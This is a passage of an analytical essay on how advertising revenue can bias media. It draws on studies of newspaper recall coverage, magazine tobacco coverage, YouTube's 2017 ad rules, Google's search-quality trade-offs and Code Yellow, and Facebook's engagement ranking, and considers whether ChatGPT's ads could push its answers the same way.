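Recalls help with the causal problem because readers want coverage of them and advertisers don't. A manufacturer may well advertise most where many people drive its cars, but those people also want more news about its recalls, which survey data on car ownership confirmed. Reader demand should therefore have increased coverage in the newspapers with the most ads, but coverage fell. That removes reader demand as the most obvious innocent explanation, though manufacturers may still have favoured newspapers that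 were already gentle with them.

Beattie and colleagues also studied the arrival of Craigslist, a classified ads website that took revenue from newspapers. It reached different cities at different times, and car makers didn't control that timing. Where Craigslist arrived, newspapers relied more on their remaining advertisers and the bias grew. This supports the dependence explanation better than the fund study could, because it follows newspapers as their finances changed. Competition for readers from other newspapers reduced the bias. Beattie and colleagues also report that less coverage of recalls was associated with more fatal car accidents, though they call this evidence only suggestive.

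The evidence on cigarettes is older and more mixed. Warner, Goldenhar and McLaughlin (1992), in *Cigarette advertising and magazine coverage of the hazards of smoking*, analysed 99 US magazines over 25 years between 1959 and 1986. In a given year, a magazine without cigarette ads had an 11.9% chance of publishing an article on the risks of smoking, compared with 8.3% for a magazine with them. After adjustment for other influences, the odds were about a quarter lower for magazines with cigarette ads (odds ratio 0.73). But the 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 0.42 to 1.30. That range includes 1, which means no difference, so this comparison alone doesn't show an effect.

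The difference was clearer among women's magazines. Those without cigarette ads had an 11.7% chance of covering the risks of smoking, compared with 5.0% for those that ran them. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.13, with an interval of 0.02 to 0.69, so the reduction in the odds could be anywhere from 31% to 98%. The result held across the whole sample when cigarette advertising was measured by its share of ad revenue. A magazine with the average share, only 6%, was 38% less likely to cover the risks of smoking than a magazine with no cigarette ads.

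Warner and colleagues addressed the causal problem only by controlling for other factors that might affect coverage. Tobacco companies could have spent most in magazines that already took little interest in health, which would also produce a link between revenue share and lack of coverage. The study therefore provides the weakest evidence of causation of the three, though its result is consistent with the other two.

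### YouTube after the 2017 boycotts

YouTube pays independent creators a share of the money from ads shown with their videos. Advertisers don't commission or edit these videos, so ads and content are formally separate.

In February 2017 *The Times* of London reported that ads for well-known brands were running with extremist videos. The British government and *The Guardian* suspended their YouTube advertising in March over these placements, and AT&T, Verizon and Johnson & Johnson soon did the same in the United States. YouTube responded by tightening its rules on which videos could earn ad money and by relying on software to classify them. A video that followed all of YouTube's rules on what people may publish could still earn little or nothing because it contained strong language, violence or a controversial subject, in which case its creator saw a yellow dollar sign next to it.

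Many creators changed their videos. They bleeped out swear words, replaced words such as "suicide" with euphemisms, and kept disputed subjects out of their titles or avoided those subjects altogether. Others kept their subjects and asked viewers to pay them directly. In November 2022 YouTube restricted ads on videos with strong swearing near the start, which gave creators a financial reason to save it for later. YouTube relaxed the rule a few months later, after creators protested.

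This evidence is less precise than the newspaper studies. Much of it comes from creators' own accounts, and those who lost income had a strong reason to complain. YouTube was also changing its recommendations and its rules on harmful videos in those years, so it is hard to say how much of the change came from the ad rules. The swearing rule is a clearer example because it affected what a video could earn, not whether it could stay on the site.

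YouTube changed only the rule that assigns ads, which is *g* in the notation used earlier for chatbots. The content changed anyway, because its creators' income depended on the ads *g* assigned.

### Advertiser-friendly tuning in a chatbot

Suppose the student asks whether a particular laptop is reliable, and its maker has recalled a battery that can catch fire. A model tuned to soften criticism of large sponsors might mention a "battery issue" near the end of its reply, or leave it out unless she asks. This could happen without any instruction that names the maker. The people who compare draft replies during post-training could follow a guideline that calls for "balanced" treatment of companies, and the model would learn to give the milder replies they reward. This would violate broad neutrality even if the guideline protected every company equally, and would also violate narrow neutrality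 if it protected only big advertisers.

Tuning could also make answers on disputed subjects blander. If asked whether a government's new immigration law is working, the model might give each side one vague sentence and suggest consulting other sources. This wouldn't favor any one sponsor, but it would make more conversations acceptable to advertisers in general. This is closer to what happened on YouTube.

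The newspaper studies suggest that OpenAI currently has little reason to protect individual sponsors, because it depends far less on all its advertisers together than *Kiplinger's* did on a single industry. But a small share of revenue doesn't rule out influence, since the cigarette study found less coverage at magazines that got only 6% of their ad revenue from tobacco. Having many advertisers also offers OpenAI less protection if many of them are in the same trade and want the same subject avoided.

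Pressure toward blandness doesn't depend on any one advertiser, because most of them want to avoid the same subjects. On YouTube, a creator sees the yellow dollar sign and rewrites the next video to get paid, but a chatbot's model has no such incentive and changes only when the company retrains it or rewrites its instructions. Tuning the model to suit advertisers is therefore easier to prevent, since one company can forbid it. It would also be more serious, because a single decision would change the answers everyone gets from the model, whereas on YouTube some creators went on covering the unprofitable subjects.

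Blandness alone would be poor evidence of such tuning, since companies also make their models cautious to avoid lawsuits, protect vulnerable users or escape accusations of political bias. Recalls would be a better test, as they were for newspapers. Testers could ask a chatbot about many manufacturers' recalls before and after some of the companies began to advertise, and see whether answers about the advertisers became softer than answers about the rest.

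### Brand suitability in ChatGPT

In October 2026, OpenAI made Negative Phrases available to qualifying advertisers with narrow placement requirements, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026). An airline, for example, might use the phrase "plane crash" to keep its ad out of conversations about crashes. OpenAI's own placement rules also apply.

OpenAI is also developing brand suitability pilots with DoubleVerify and Integral Ad Science, two companies that check where ads have appeared on behalf of advertisers. Lidiane Jones, who runs Integral Ad Science, said the company would assess OpenAI's safeguards across many scenarios while preserving the privacy of real conversations. That suggests it will use test conversations, not users' chats.

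Advertisers had reason to want such checks. In Digiday's *OpenAI ads boss David Dugan on third-party measurement*, published about four months after the ads began, the analyst Claire Holubowskyj noted that OpenAI had refused to share the contents of chats with advertisers, which left them dependent on outside verification. The refusal also makes a boycott like the one in 2017 harder to start, because anyone watching a YouTube video could see whose ad ran with it, while a ChatGPT conversation is private unless the user publishes it. A poor result from an outside evaluator could still give advertisers a shared complaint.

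OpenAI can satisfy even very cautious advertisers by controlling where their ads appear, without changing the model's answers. If an airline blocks the keyword "plane crash", a user who asks about a crash should get the same answer as before, without the airline's ad. Withholding the ad may even help neutrality, because OpenAI then has no ad revenue at stake in that conversation.

Withholding ads creates a risk because it costs OpenAI money. If blocked phrases removed the ad from 5% of a million conversations about air travel, nothing replaced it, and each ad would have earned 6 cents, OpenAI would lose $3,000. If the filter reads the model's replies as well as the user's questions, the company could recover part of that sum by training the model to mention crashes less often. It would be foolish to try this for $3,000, but the temptation grows with the number of conversations and blocked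 subjects.

No public evidence shows that OpenAI has tuned ChatGPT's answers to suit advertisers, whether by softening criticism of sponsors or by making answers on disputed subjects blander. The brand suitability pilots are unlikely to settle the question, because they test whether a conversation is suitable for an ad. A model that had learned to leave out the battery recall could pass that test more easily than one that mentioned it.

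## Google Search: when better free results cost ad clicks

A free link and a paid link on a search page often serve the same purpose for the reader, while a magazine article and the ad beside it usually don't. Someone who types an airline's name wants the airline's website, and either link will take them there. If the free link appears at the top, the airline has little reason to pay for the paid one.

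Google's founders described this problem before they sold any ads. Brin and Page (1998) presented the prototype they built as Stanford doctoral students in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, and discussed advertising in an appendix. A major search engine had failed to return a large airline's homepage when they searched for the airline by name, and the airline had bought an expensive ad for that search. Better results would have made the ad unnecessary and might have lost the search engine that revenue. Brin and Page expected search engines funded by ads to be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers".

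The airline story doesn't prove that anyone hid the homepage on purpose. Search engines were bad at many things in the late 1990s, and the same paper reports that one popular engine's top result for "Bill Clinton" was a joke of the day. But the company had a reason to fix the Clinton result, whereas fixing the airline's could have reduced its ad revenue.

Brin and Page also discussed OpenText, a search engine that reportedly sold the top places in its results. Users were furious, and OpenText soon stopped being a serious competitor. Brin and Page thought the market would tolerate subtler bias, because even experts find it hard to judge a search engine. A search company could, for example, slightly raise the scores of friendly businesses and lower those of its competitors.

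Google began selling search ads in 2000, and it says nobody can pay for a higher place among the organic results. That rule forbids what OpenText did, but it does not cover the airline's missing homepage. The airline had paid only for its ad, and the search engine could profit simply by not fixing a bad result.

### How free results compete with ads

In *Search Engines*, White (2013) presents an economic model of this conflict. A search engine earns money only when someone clicks an ad, and White cites research showing that people were about five times as likely to click an unpaid link. Other media also have to balance content against ads, but White argues that search engines face an extra difficulty because their unpaid results compete with advertisers for the same sale.

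In the model, people use a search engine to learn about a product and find shops that sell it. The engine, which has no rivals, sets its advertising fee and the quality of its unpaid results. If only a few shops advertise, they can charge shoppers high prices, and the engine can take the resulting profits through the fee. But fewer people search if they expect high prices. Better unpaid results bring some of them back, but also include more shops that sell the same product without paying the fee. These shops take some of the sales and push down the price.

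White writes the engine's profit as

profit = (1 − *λ*) × *m* × *D* × (*p* − *c*)

where *m* is the number of people who search, *D* is the share of them who buy at price *p*, and *c* is what the product costs the shop. The share of the shops' profits that goes to unpaid shops, and so escapes the engine, is *λ*. (This is a different *λ* from the revenue weight in the first section.) Raising quality increases both *m* and *λ*, so the engine stops improving its results when the profit from extra searchers no longer makes up for what the unpaid shops take.

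How much free competition the engine allows its advertisers to face depends on how much searchers care about quality. In White's numerical example, a number *γ* between 0 and 1 measures how strongly better results reduce the effort of searching. If *γ* is 0.2, the formulas give a market of four shops, where those in the free results get a sixth of the profits and the price is 0.20 on a scale where the most any buyer would pay is 1. If *γ* is 0.5, there are seven shops, those in the free results get a third of the profits, and the price falls to 0.125. The engine allows more free competition when *γ* is higher because it would otherwise lose too many searchers.

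White's 2008 draft of *Search Engines* made a stronger claim, that the engine has an incentive not to offer the best possible results even when they cost nothing to produce. In the 2013 version, White also considered quality that the engine has to pay for, such as faster results, and found that it might provide too little or too much. The engine mainly tries to attract people who are undecided about using it at all. If those people are novices who benefit greatly from an improvement, the engine may spend more on it than the average user's benefit would justify. If they hardly notice the improvement, the engine will spend too little, even though regular users would value it.

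Some kinds of quality in free results don't reduce ad clicks. White gives the example of someone who needs to know which replacement cartridge fits a water filter. If a noncommercial page answers the question, the person is ready to buy and may click an ad, but if the answer comes from a page that also links to a shop, the advertisers may lose the sale. White suggests this is one reason Wikipedia, which carries no ads, so often appears near the top of search results.

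### A simple illustration

The following calculation is much simpler than White's model and is only an illustration. Suppose a company can set the quality of its free answers, *q*, anywhere from 0 to 1. Better answers attract more people, so the number of users is 1 + *aq*. They also leave people with less reason to click an ad, so ad clicks per user are 1 − *bq*. If every click earns the same amount, revenue is proportional to

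*R*(*q*) = (1 + *aq*)(1 − *bq*)

The slope of this curve is *a* − *b* − 2*abq*, which is zero at the peak, where *q* = (*a* − *b*)/(2*ab*). The table uses *b* = 0.4, so the best answers reduce clicks per user by 40%. It compares an audience that grows by half when quality goes from 0 to 1 with one that doubles.

| Quality *q* | Revenue if *a* = 0.5 | Revenue if *a* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
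| 0.25 | **1.013** | 1.125 |
| 0.50 | 1.000 | 1.200 |
| 0.75 | 0.963 | **1.225** |
| 1 | 0.900 | 1.200 |

With the less responsive audience, the company earns most at a quality of only 0.25, and offering its best answers would cost it 11% of that revenue. With the more responsive audience, revenue peaks at a quality of 0.75, and offering the best answers would cost only 2%. Users who leave more readily therefore protect quality, but not completely. With *b* at 0.4, the audience would have to triple for the best answers to be the most profitable. If *b* were 0.5 or more, no increase in users would be enough.

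No ad or bid affects the answers in this calculation. The money affects only the company's choice of *q*, so this is a case of withheld quality, which violates broad neutrality but not narrow neutrality.

### The 2019 Code Yellow

Google keeps its search and ads teams apart so that search engineers can work without pressure from the people responsible for revenue. Documents from the US Justice Department's antitrust case against Google show how a revenue problem can reach the search team despite this separation. On 5 February 2019, two ads executives declared a "code yellow", an internal emergency, because search revenue was likely to end the quarter well below forecast.

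*Search revenue code yellow* (Fisher and Dischler, 2019), a trial exhibit, contains the email in which Jerry Dischler announced the emergency on behalf of himself and a colleague. It gives three causes: the number of searches was growing more slowly than expected, especially on desktop; changes meant to raise revenue were running late; and some advertisers and industries were spending less. The executives asked the search team and the team behind Chrome, Google's browser, each to put one person in charge of finding out why search growth had slowed. The emergency would end once revenue had met the forecast for at least a week and the planned revenue changes were on track. Dischler asked recipients not to forward the email, partly because Google's managers prided themselves on "not asking our teams to worry about revenue".

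The slowdown may have had nothing to do with the quality of the results. Darin Fisher, who forwarded the email to Ben Gomes, then head of search, suspected that the spread of Windows 10 and Microsoft's Edge browser was a significant factor. Investigating a drop in use is normal work for a search team, but it was unusual for the ads executives to set the terms and for the emergency to end only when a financial condition was met.

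Gomes objected in an email to colleagues that his team was "getting too close to the money", according to The Star's *Google’s 2019 ‘Code Yellow’ blurred line between search, ads* (2023), a Bloomberg report on the trial. He accepted that Google should want more users and searches, but worried that the company thought only about growth.

Gomes also disliked that Google was then judging progress by the number of searches. He testified that a better product should help people find answers quickly. Someone who doesn't find the right page at once may make three searches instead of one, so this engagement metric can rise when results get worse. Counting messages in a chatbot would have the same flaw.

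The emergency lasted about seven weeks. As it ended, Prabhakar Raghavan, who ran advertising, praised the engineers but warned that the number of searches was still too low and that the annual plan would need "drastic steps". Gomes drafted a reply saying his team could easily increase searches in the short term by making the product worse, for example by turning off spelling correction or undoing ranking improvements. He showed the draft to other executives but never sent it to Raghavan, and he testified that Google would never do these things.

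Gomes raised these options in the draft to explain why the metric was dangerous. The draft is therefore better evidence that he opposed them than a confession, as it is sometimes taken to be. He and Raghavan then met and agreed to replace the metric with one that counts groups of searches. If a group contains all the searches someone makes for one purpose, making them search again for that purpose would no longer improve the score.

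Still, the separation depended on people as well as rules. Gomes left the job about a year later, and Raghavan later led both search and advertising. A company can keep its ad software entirely separate from its ranking software and still make one executive responsible for the results of both.

Other documents show that the teams kept cooperating after the emergency. *Google Revenue Emergency Blurred Line Between Search, Ads*, a commentary on the technology blog Pixel Envy, describes an internal presentation from April 2019 that claimed a "strong separation between Ads and Search" and also described the two teams as working together to recapture searches with commercial intent. The blog warns against assuming the worst, since better shopping results also benefit people who want to buy something. MediaPost's *Emails Show Google Ads, Search, Chrome Execs Plotting To Boost Revenue* describes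 executives trying to bring forward a new mobile layout to May 2019, because a later launch would contribute to revenue for half the quarter at most. The emails show that revenue affected the timing of the layout change, but not that it affected which results appeared.

Google responded to the trial evidence by saying that organic results "are not affected by our ads systems" or by the ads shown for a search. Nothing in these documents contradicts that. Gomes was worried instead about what Google's managers were asking the search team to improve.

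### Quality, prices and labels

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text ads shown with it, largely through deals that made Google the default search engine in browsers and on phones. His opinion cites a 2020 internal study in which Google concluded that it could significantly reduce the quality of its search results without losing search revenue.

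This is the closest real evidence for the mechanism in the illustration. It suggests that users responded so weakly to quality that Google would have lost nothing by making its results worse, but it doesn't show that Google did so. Mehta also found that Google had the best search engine in the industry, partly through skilled engineering and innovation. Google attributes its roughly 90% share of searches to a superior product. A company can have the best product and still hold back improvements, but the court did not find that Google had degraded organic results to sell ads.

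The evidence about advertisers is stronger. *United States & Co-Plaintiff States v. Google LLC*, a set of slides by the economist Mark Israel, quotes Mehta's finding that Google profitably raised prices for text ads "substantially above the competitive level". Google also made the ads worse for advertisers by giving them less information about the searches that had triggered their ads and no longer letting them opt out of keyword matching, which allows Google to show an ad for searches other than the exact words the advertiser chose.

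A company that can treat its advertisers this way has little need to protect any one of them, unlike a magazine that depends on a few fund families. So Google's power over advertisers reduces the risk to narrow neutrality. But it increases the risk to broad neutrality, because higher prices mean Google loses more money on each lost click. In the illustration, doubling the price of a click doesn't move the peak, but it doubles the revenue the company gives up by offering its best answers. A company that weighs users' interests against revenue would then move closer to the revenue peak.

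Google could also get more ad clicks without changing its results by making the ads look more like them. Pixel Envy's *Ads in Artificial Intelligence* describes how the coloured background behind Google's ads faded to white, while the words "sponsored link" were replaced by a small yellow "Ad" badge and then by small bold text. Apple also made ads in its App Store blend in with ordinary results. ChatGPT's ads have a grey background and the word "Sponsored", and are already barely distinct, according to the blog. Google made its changes over years, and a user who compared one version with the next would probably not have objected. OpenAI could make similar changes and still keep its promise that ads are labelled and separate from answers.

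The court case has done little to change these incentives. In September 2025 Mehta declined to make Google sell Chrome, but he banned exclusive distribution deals, including deals for Google's chatbot Gemini, and ordered Google to share some of its search data with competitors. These remedies are meant to make it easier for people to use a rival, which in the illustration means raising *a*. They don't specify which metrics Google should use for its search team or how it should set the quality of its results. Both sides appealed in early 2026.

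### Whether a complete chatbot answer costs a click

The Google Search example applies to chatbots only if a better answer reduces clicks on the ad below it. Nobody outside the companies can easily measure this, and the effect probably varies a lot between questions.

Suppose the student asks how two kinds of laptop processor differ. A clear explanation may make her more confident about buying, and so more likely to click the computer maker's card. If so, *b* is negative, and the company earns more by giving a better answer. This case is like White's page about the water filter.

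If a user asks ChatGPT which laptop to buy, and it recommends a specific model and says where it is cheapest, she no longer needs the ad to find a shop. She might still click the ad if it offers the recommended laptop at a good price, but if it offers a different one, she has a reason to ignore it. If ChatGPT suggests adding memory to her old laptop instead, the computer maker loses the sale. OpenAI has no reason to make ChatGPT worse at explaining things, but it could earn more from answers that don't name a model or a shop, or that never question whether she needs to buy anything.

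Brin and Page themselves noted a limit to this argument. However good a search engine is, some advertisers will pay to persuade people to switch products or to promote something new. Another laptop maker can still use an ad to win the student over from the recommended model, perhaps more effectively now that she knows what she wants. Good answers might then change which ads succeed without reducing total clicks.

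Ad placement could make the conflict sharper in ChatGPT than in Google Search. Google usually places ads above the organic results, so people see them before they have found what they need. ChatGPT places them below the answer, when people may already have what they came for. If more complete answers reduced the share of people who click from 1.5% to 1.2%, then at $4 a click OpenAI would lose 1.2 cents each time it showed an ad, and it would need 25% more ad views to make up the loss. OpenAI therefore has a reason to care about fairly small changes in its answers, if such changes affect clicks.

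OpenAI could find out whether fuller answers reduce ad clicks by running an A/B test that gives them to some users and counts the clicks in each group. The test would not violate its published principles as long as the company did not use revenue to decide which version to keep. But the company would also learn how much money it was giving up for better answers, which might make them harder to defend internally.

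### How easily users can leave

Competition protects quality when people notice that an assistant has become worse and move to another. In some ways chatbot users can do this more easily than Google's users could. They generally choose to open ChatGPT, whereas Google paid to be the default search engine. They can also paste the same question into several free assistants and compare the answers. One competitor, Anthropic, has run television ads mocking the idea of ads in a chatbot. In the newspaper research, competition for readers reduced the bias in coverage of car recalls, which also gives some reason for optimism.

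But an alternative that is easy to reach may still attract few people. *In Google we trust*, by the economists Burguet, Caminal and Ellman, accepts Google's argument that other search engines are "just one click away" but lists reasons this restrains Google only weakly. Small switching costs add up, people have habits, and they are slow to notice when quality falls. The paper also cites a model by Argenton and Prüfer in which a search engine with an early lead learns from its users' past searches and eventually takes over the market.

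All of these apply to ChatGPT to some degree. Its memory and chat history make it more useful to someone who has used it for a year, and a rival would start without that history. OpenAI also has 1.2 billion weekly users to learn from. Switching helps only if the alternative is better, and if several large assistants sell ads, as Google already does in AI Mode, its conversational search feature, they may all have a reason to stop improving their free answers at the same point.

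ChatGPT also differs from Google Search in having paid plans. A free user who becomes a subscriber brings in far more than a few ad clicks, so OpenAI has a reason to impress free users that Google never had. Suppose each user in the illustration is worth an extra amount *k*, for the chance that they later subscribe. Revenue becomes (1 + *aq*)(1 + *k* − *bq*). With *a* at 0.5 and *b* at 0.4, the quality that maximizes revenue rises from 0.25 to 1 as *k* rises from 0 to 0.6. Since OpenAI still gets only about 4% to 6% of its revenue from ads, this is the best commercial argument that it will not hold back quality to protect clicks.

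The argument depends on good free answers persuading people to subscribe. Bad free answers could also persuade them, if they believe that the paid answers are better. Someone dissatisfied with Google Search can only put up with it or leave, but someone dissatisfied with free ChatGPT can also pay OpenAI for a subscription. OpenAI would then profit from the dissatisfaction, and *k* would rise as *q* fell.

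## Social media feeds: separate ads, content ranked for engagement

On Google Search, a good free result can draw a click away from an ad. Posts in a social media feed rarely compete with ads like this, because most people don't open Facebook to find a shop. They scroll through posts from friends and publishers and see an occasional labelled ad. Buying an ad doesn't move anyone else's post up or down, so feeds separate ads from content much as ChatGPT does. But a social media company can show more ads to people who scroll for longer or come back more often, which gives it a reason to rank posts by how well they hold attention. Critics of ads in chatbots cite this precedent more than any other.

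Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, report that Facebook took in $86 billion in 2020, nearly all of it from selling users' attention to advertisers on Facebook and Instagram. Nearly three billion people used Facebook, and they spent most of their time there on the News Feed, a personalized list of posts.

### How Facebook scored a post

In 2017 people were commenting, liking and resharing less on Facebook than before. The company's staff never fully explained the decline, though they suspected that professional videos were crowding out posts from ordinary users. They feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook. In January 2018 the company announced a new way of ranking posts. Mosseri (2018), then head of the News Feed, wrote in *Bringing People Closer Together* that Facebook would predict which posts each person might want to interact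 with and give priority to those that started conversations. The company called its new measure "meaningful social interactions", or MSI.

Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* uses internal documents disclosed by former employee Frances Haugen to describe how Facebook built its points system for ranking posts in just over a month. Facebook surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. It also ran experiments in which some posts got extra likes or comments, and used the results to predict how many more posts people would write after getting each kind of feedback. The points therefore partly reflected what would keep people posting, which was useful to Facebook whether or not people found the feedback meaningful.

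| Action | Points in early 2018 | Later changes |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | |
| Reaction emoji, such as "love" or "angry" | 5 | 4 later in 2018, then 1.5 in 2020; from September 2020, 0 for "angry" and 2 for "love" and "sad" |
| Reshare without added text | 5 | |
| Substantial comment, message or reshare | 30 | |

The later changes in the table come from Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*. Facebook multiplied the points by a number for how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. In simplified form, the score of a post for one user was the sum, over all the actions, of

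(chance that the user takes the action) × (points for the action) × (closeness)

Suppose, using invented figures, that a user has a 40% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 2% chance of writing a substantial comment on it. Interactions with friends count in full, so the photo scores 0.4 + (0.02 × 30) = 1.0. Somebody in the user's hiking group posts an article about immigration. The user has a 5% chance of liking it, a 5% chance of clicking "angry" and a 10% chance of writing a substantial comment, so it scores 0.05 + (0.05 × 5) + (0.1 × 30) = 3.3. The weaker relationship halves that to 1.65, but the article still appears above the photo. An insult of a few words earned as many points as a kind reply of the same length. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, once encouraged a user to click "angry" to signal dislike, although the click would make Facebook show similar posts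 more often.

### Less time, more visits

Zuckerberg presented the change as a sacrifice and said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform did fall, but that tests in August 2018 showed the change had slowed the decline in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. Metz cites a November 2019 research note in which staff reported that revenue and time spent looking at the feed had risen. Daily use went up in both accounts. Their findings on time spent may refer to different things, since time on the feed is only part of time on Facebook.

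A company can therefore stop pursuing time spent and still optimize for engagement. Mosseri told CNN that Facebook had been "slightly overvaluing how much time people spend on our platform". That sounds much like OpenAI's pledge not to optimize for time spent in ChatGPT. The pledge wouldn't prevent OpenAI from making a change like Facebook's, and until December OpenAI's main business metric was its number of weekly users, a measure similar to the daily count that rose at Facebook.

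Facebook also revised its approach when its new metric, MSI, didn't help growth. In April 2018 staff found that MSI was reducing daily use on Android phones in India, and by the end of September Facebook was combining it with more video in 11 countries. Early in 2019 the ranking team concluded that pursuing MSI no longer increased the number of sessions, and that ranking public content was a better strategy. The number of sessions would have mattered much less if Facebook had only wanted to make interactions more meaningful.

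### What Facebook's researchers found

Facebook surveyed its users repeatedly in the summer of 2018, and many said their feeds had got worse. That autumn Jonah Peretti, who ran the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to a Facebook executive that the ranking favoured divisive posts and that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". A BuzzFeed list mocking white people had received 16,000 comments, many from people criticizing BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while BuzzFeed's posts about animals and self-care did poorly. In November a Facebook researcher found that BuzzFeed links with more negative comments also got more clicks, and that the same was true well beyond BuzzFeed.

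Political parties told Facebook's researchers something similar. A party in Poland estimated that half its posts had been negative before the change and 80% afterwards. Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement.

These complaints deserve some skepticism. BuzzFeed depended on Facebook for traffic and lost 13% of its visits in the first half of 2018, and a party that runs negative posts has an incentive to blame the ranking. The correlation between negative comments and clicks also doesn't show that one causes the other, since a controversial article may attract both. A later change to Facebook's formula provides better evidence. Facebook had been boosting posts that were likely to collect shares and comments as they passed down a chain of reshares. When staff reduced this boost for civic and health posts, less false content spread.

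In April 2020, Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, proposed extending that fix to other subjects. In her account of the meeting, Zuckerberg was open to testing it, but "we wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI [engagement] impact". More than a year later, Facebook announced that it was gradually expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts.

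The "angry" reaction took about as long to fix. Data scientists confirmed in 2019 that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or low-quality news. Facebook considered cutting the reaction's points that year but decided against it, then cut them to zero in September 2020. Users began to see less misinformation and less graphic violence, and they were just as active as before, according to an internal document that Merrill and Oremus cite. Facebook was able to remove this harmful incentive without the trade-off it had feared, but it had kept the incentive for three years. The change also left most of the formula alone. In the example above, the immigration article's score falls only from 1.65 to about 1.53, because nearly all of it comes from comments.

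Adding safeguards on top of the formula didn't always work either. Facebook could halve the score of a post that its software flagged as harmful. An average post scored a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few reached a billion. Halving a score that high still left the post at the top of the feed.

Facebook defended the ranking change partly by saying it had been careful. A spokeswoman told CNN that it wasn't a "sea change", because the ranking had already used likes, comments and shares, and that the company had run three tests on a subset of users before launch. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said people will exploit any optimization, which is why Facebook has a team to limit the damage. Another spokesman, Andy Stone, denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions and noted that some had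 been growing for decades. Staff also found that users considered posts from close friends and relatives more trustworthy and meaningful, so the change did some of what Zuckerberg had promised.

Facebook's interest in revenue could shape its ranking even if Facebook did not divide the world, so Stone's reply does not settle whether the ranking was neutral. Advertisers need not have asked for angrier posts, and the YouTube boycotts showed that many wanted their ads kept away from such material. Ranking posts to serve revenue was a failure of broad neutrality, even though the ads were separate from the posts.

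### Testing engagement ranking against a chronological feed

Internal memos come from one company, and outsiders can't rerun its tests. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied Twitter from the outside in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In February 2023 they recruited 806 people in the United States who used Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension copied the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers compared these with the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. They left out ads, mixed the two sets in random order, and asked participants about the emotions and politics in each tweet and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

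The table gives the difference between the two feeds in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the ratings normally vary. A positive number means the engagement feed had more of what was measured.

| Rating | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility toward the other political side | +0.24 |
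| Reader's feelings about the other side after reading | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Twitter's own randomized tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement ranking than with a chronological feed. Yet the ranking showed people political tweets that they said they wanted less than those in the chronological feed. For tweets in general, people slightly preferred the ranking's choices.

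Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the tweets that each participant most wanted to see. It contained less anger and hostility, mainly because it dropped tweets from the other political side and attacks on the participant's own side. Hostility toward the other side stayed about the same. A company that ranks by what people say they want can avoid some of the problems of ranking by engagement and still show people mostly posts they agree with.

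The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and they rated tweets one at a time, which few people do in ordinary life. The comparison also can't show that advertising was responsible, because a network funded by subscriptions might rank posts for engagement too. The paper argues that ad revenue gives companies a reason to keep people on the site longer, but it also cites platforms that kept more of their users after adding survey answers to their ranking.

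Guess and colleagues ran a larger experiment inside Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, 2023). They randomly assigned consenting users to either the usual ranking or a feed with the newest posts first. *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, a summary by CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, reports that people with the usual ranking spent 73% more time each day than the average US user, compared with 37% more for those with the chronological feed. Switching to the chronological feed therefore cut daily time by about a fifth (1.37 ÷ 1.73 = 0.79).

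According to Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views*, the chronological feed cut hateful and intolerant content almost in half. But it also showed people more content from untrustworthy sources, because Meta's ranking pushes down sources that repeatedly share misinformation. A feed ranked for engagement can also include rules that protect its users.

Guess and colleagues found no significant effect on political polarization, although their sample was large enough to detect a change of about 0.03 standard deviations in how people felt about the two parties. This counts against the strongest claims about what feeds do to their users. It doesn't contradict the Twitter study, which measured how people felt right after reading a tweet. Tech Policy Press, a site about technology and democracy, points out that stable attitudes rarely respond to short-term changes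 in a product. Milli and colleagues note that the Guess experiment could not measure how the ranking changes what people post. The Polish party would have had the same reason to attack its opponents whether or not a few participants saw its posts in chronological order.

Polarization is the wrong test for neutrality. The two experiments show that engagement ranking changes what people see and keeps them on the site longer, and a company that sells ads between posts profits from the extra time.

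### The Los Angeles verdict

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing their platforms and found that they knew the design was dangerous, according to Duffy's *Meta and YouTube found liable in social media addiction trial* (2026). A 20-year-old woman had said that getting hooked on YouTube and Instagram as a child damaged her mental health. The features at issue included recommendation algorithms and autoplaying videos, and the damages totaled $6 million, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meta & YouTube Found Guilty In Landmark Social Media Addiction Trial* (2026). The companies said they would appeal, and Google objected that YouTube is a streaming platform, not a social media site. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports that a judge refused to overturn the verdict in June.

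The jury faulted the way the companies held a child's attention, and keeping ads separate from posts was no defence. But the verdict concerned one young user's injuries, so the jury didn't have to decide whether advertising revenue had led to the design or whether the ranking gave people a slanted selection of posts.

### Hitzig's warning

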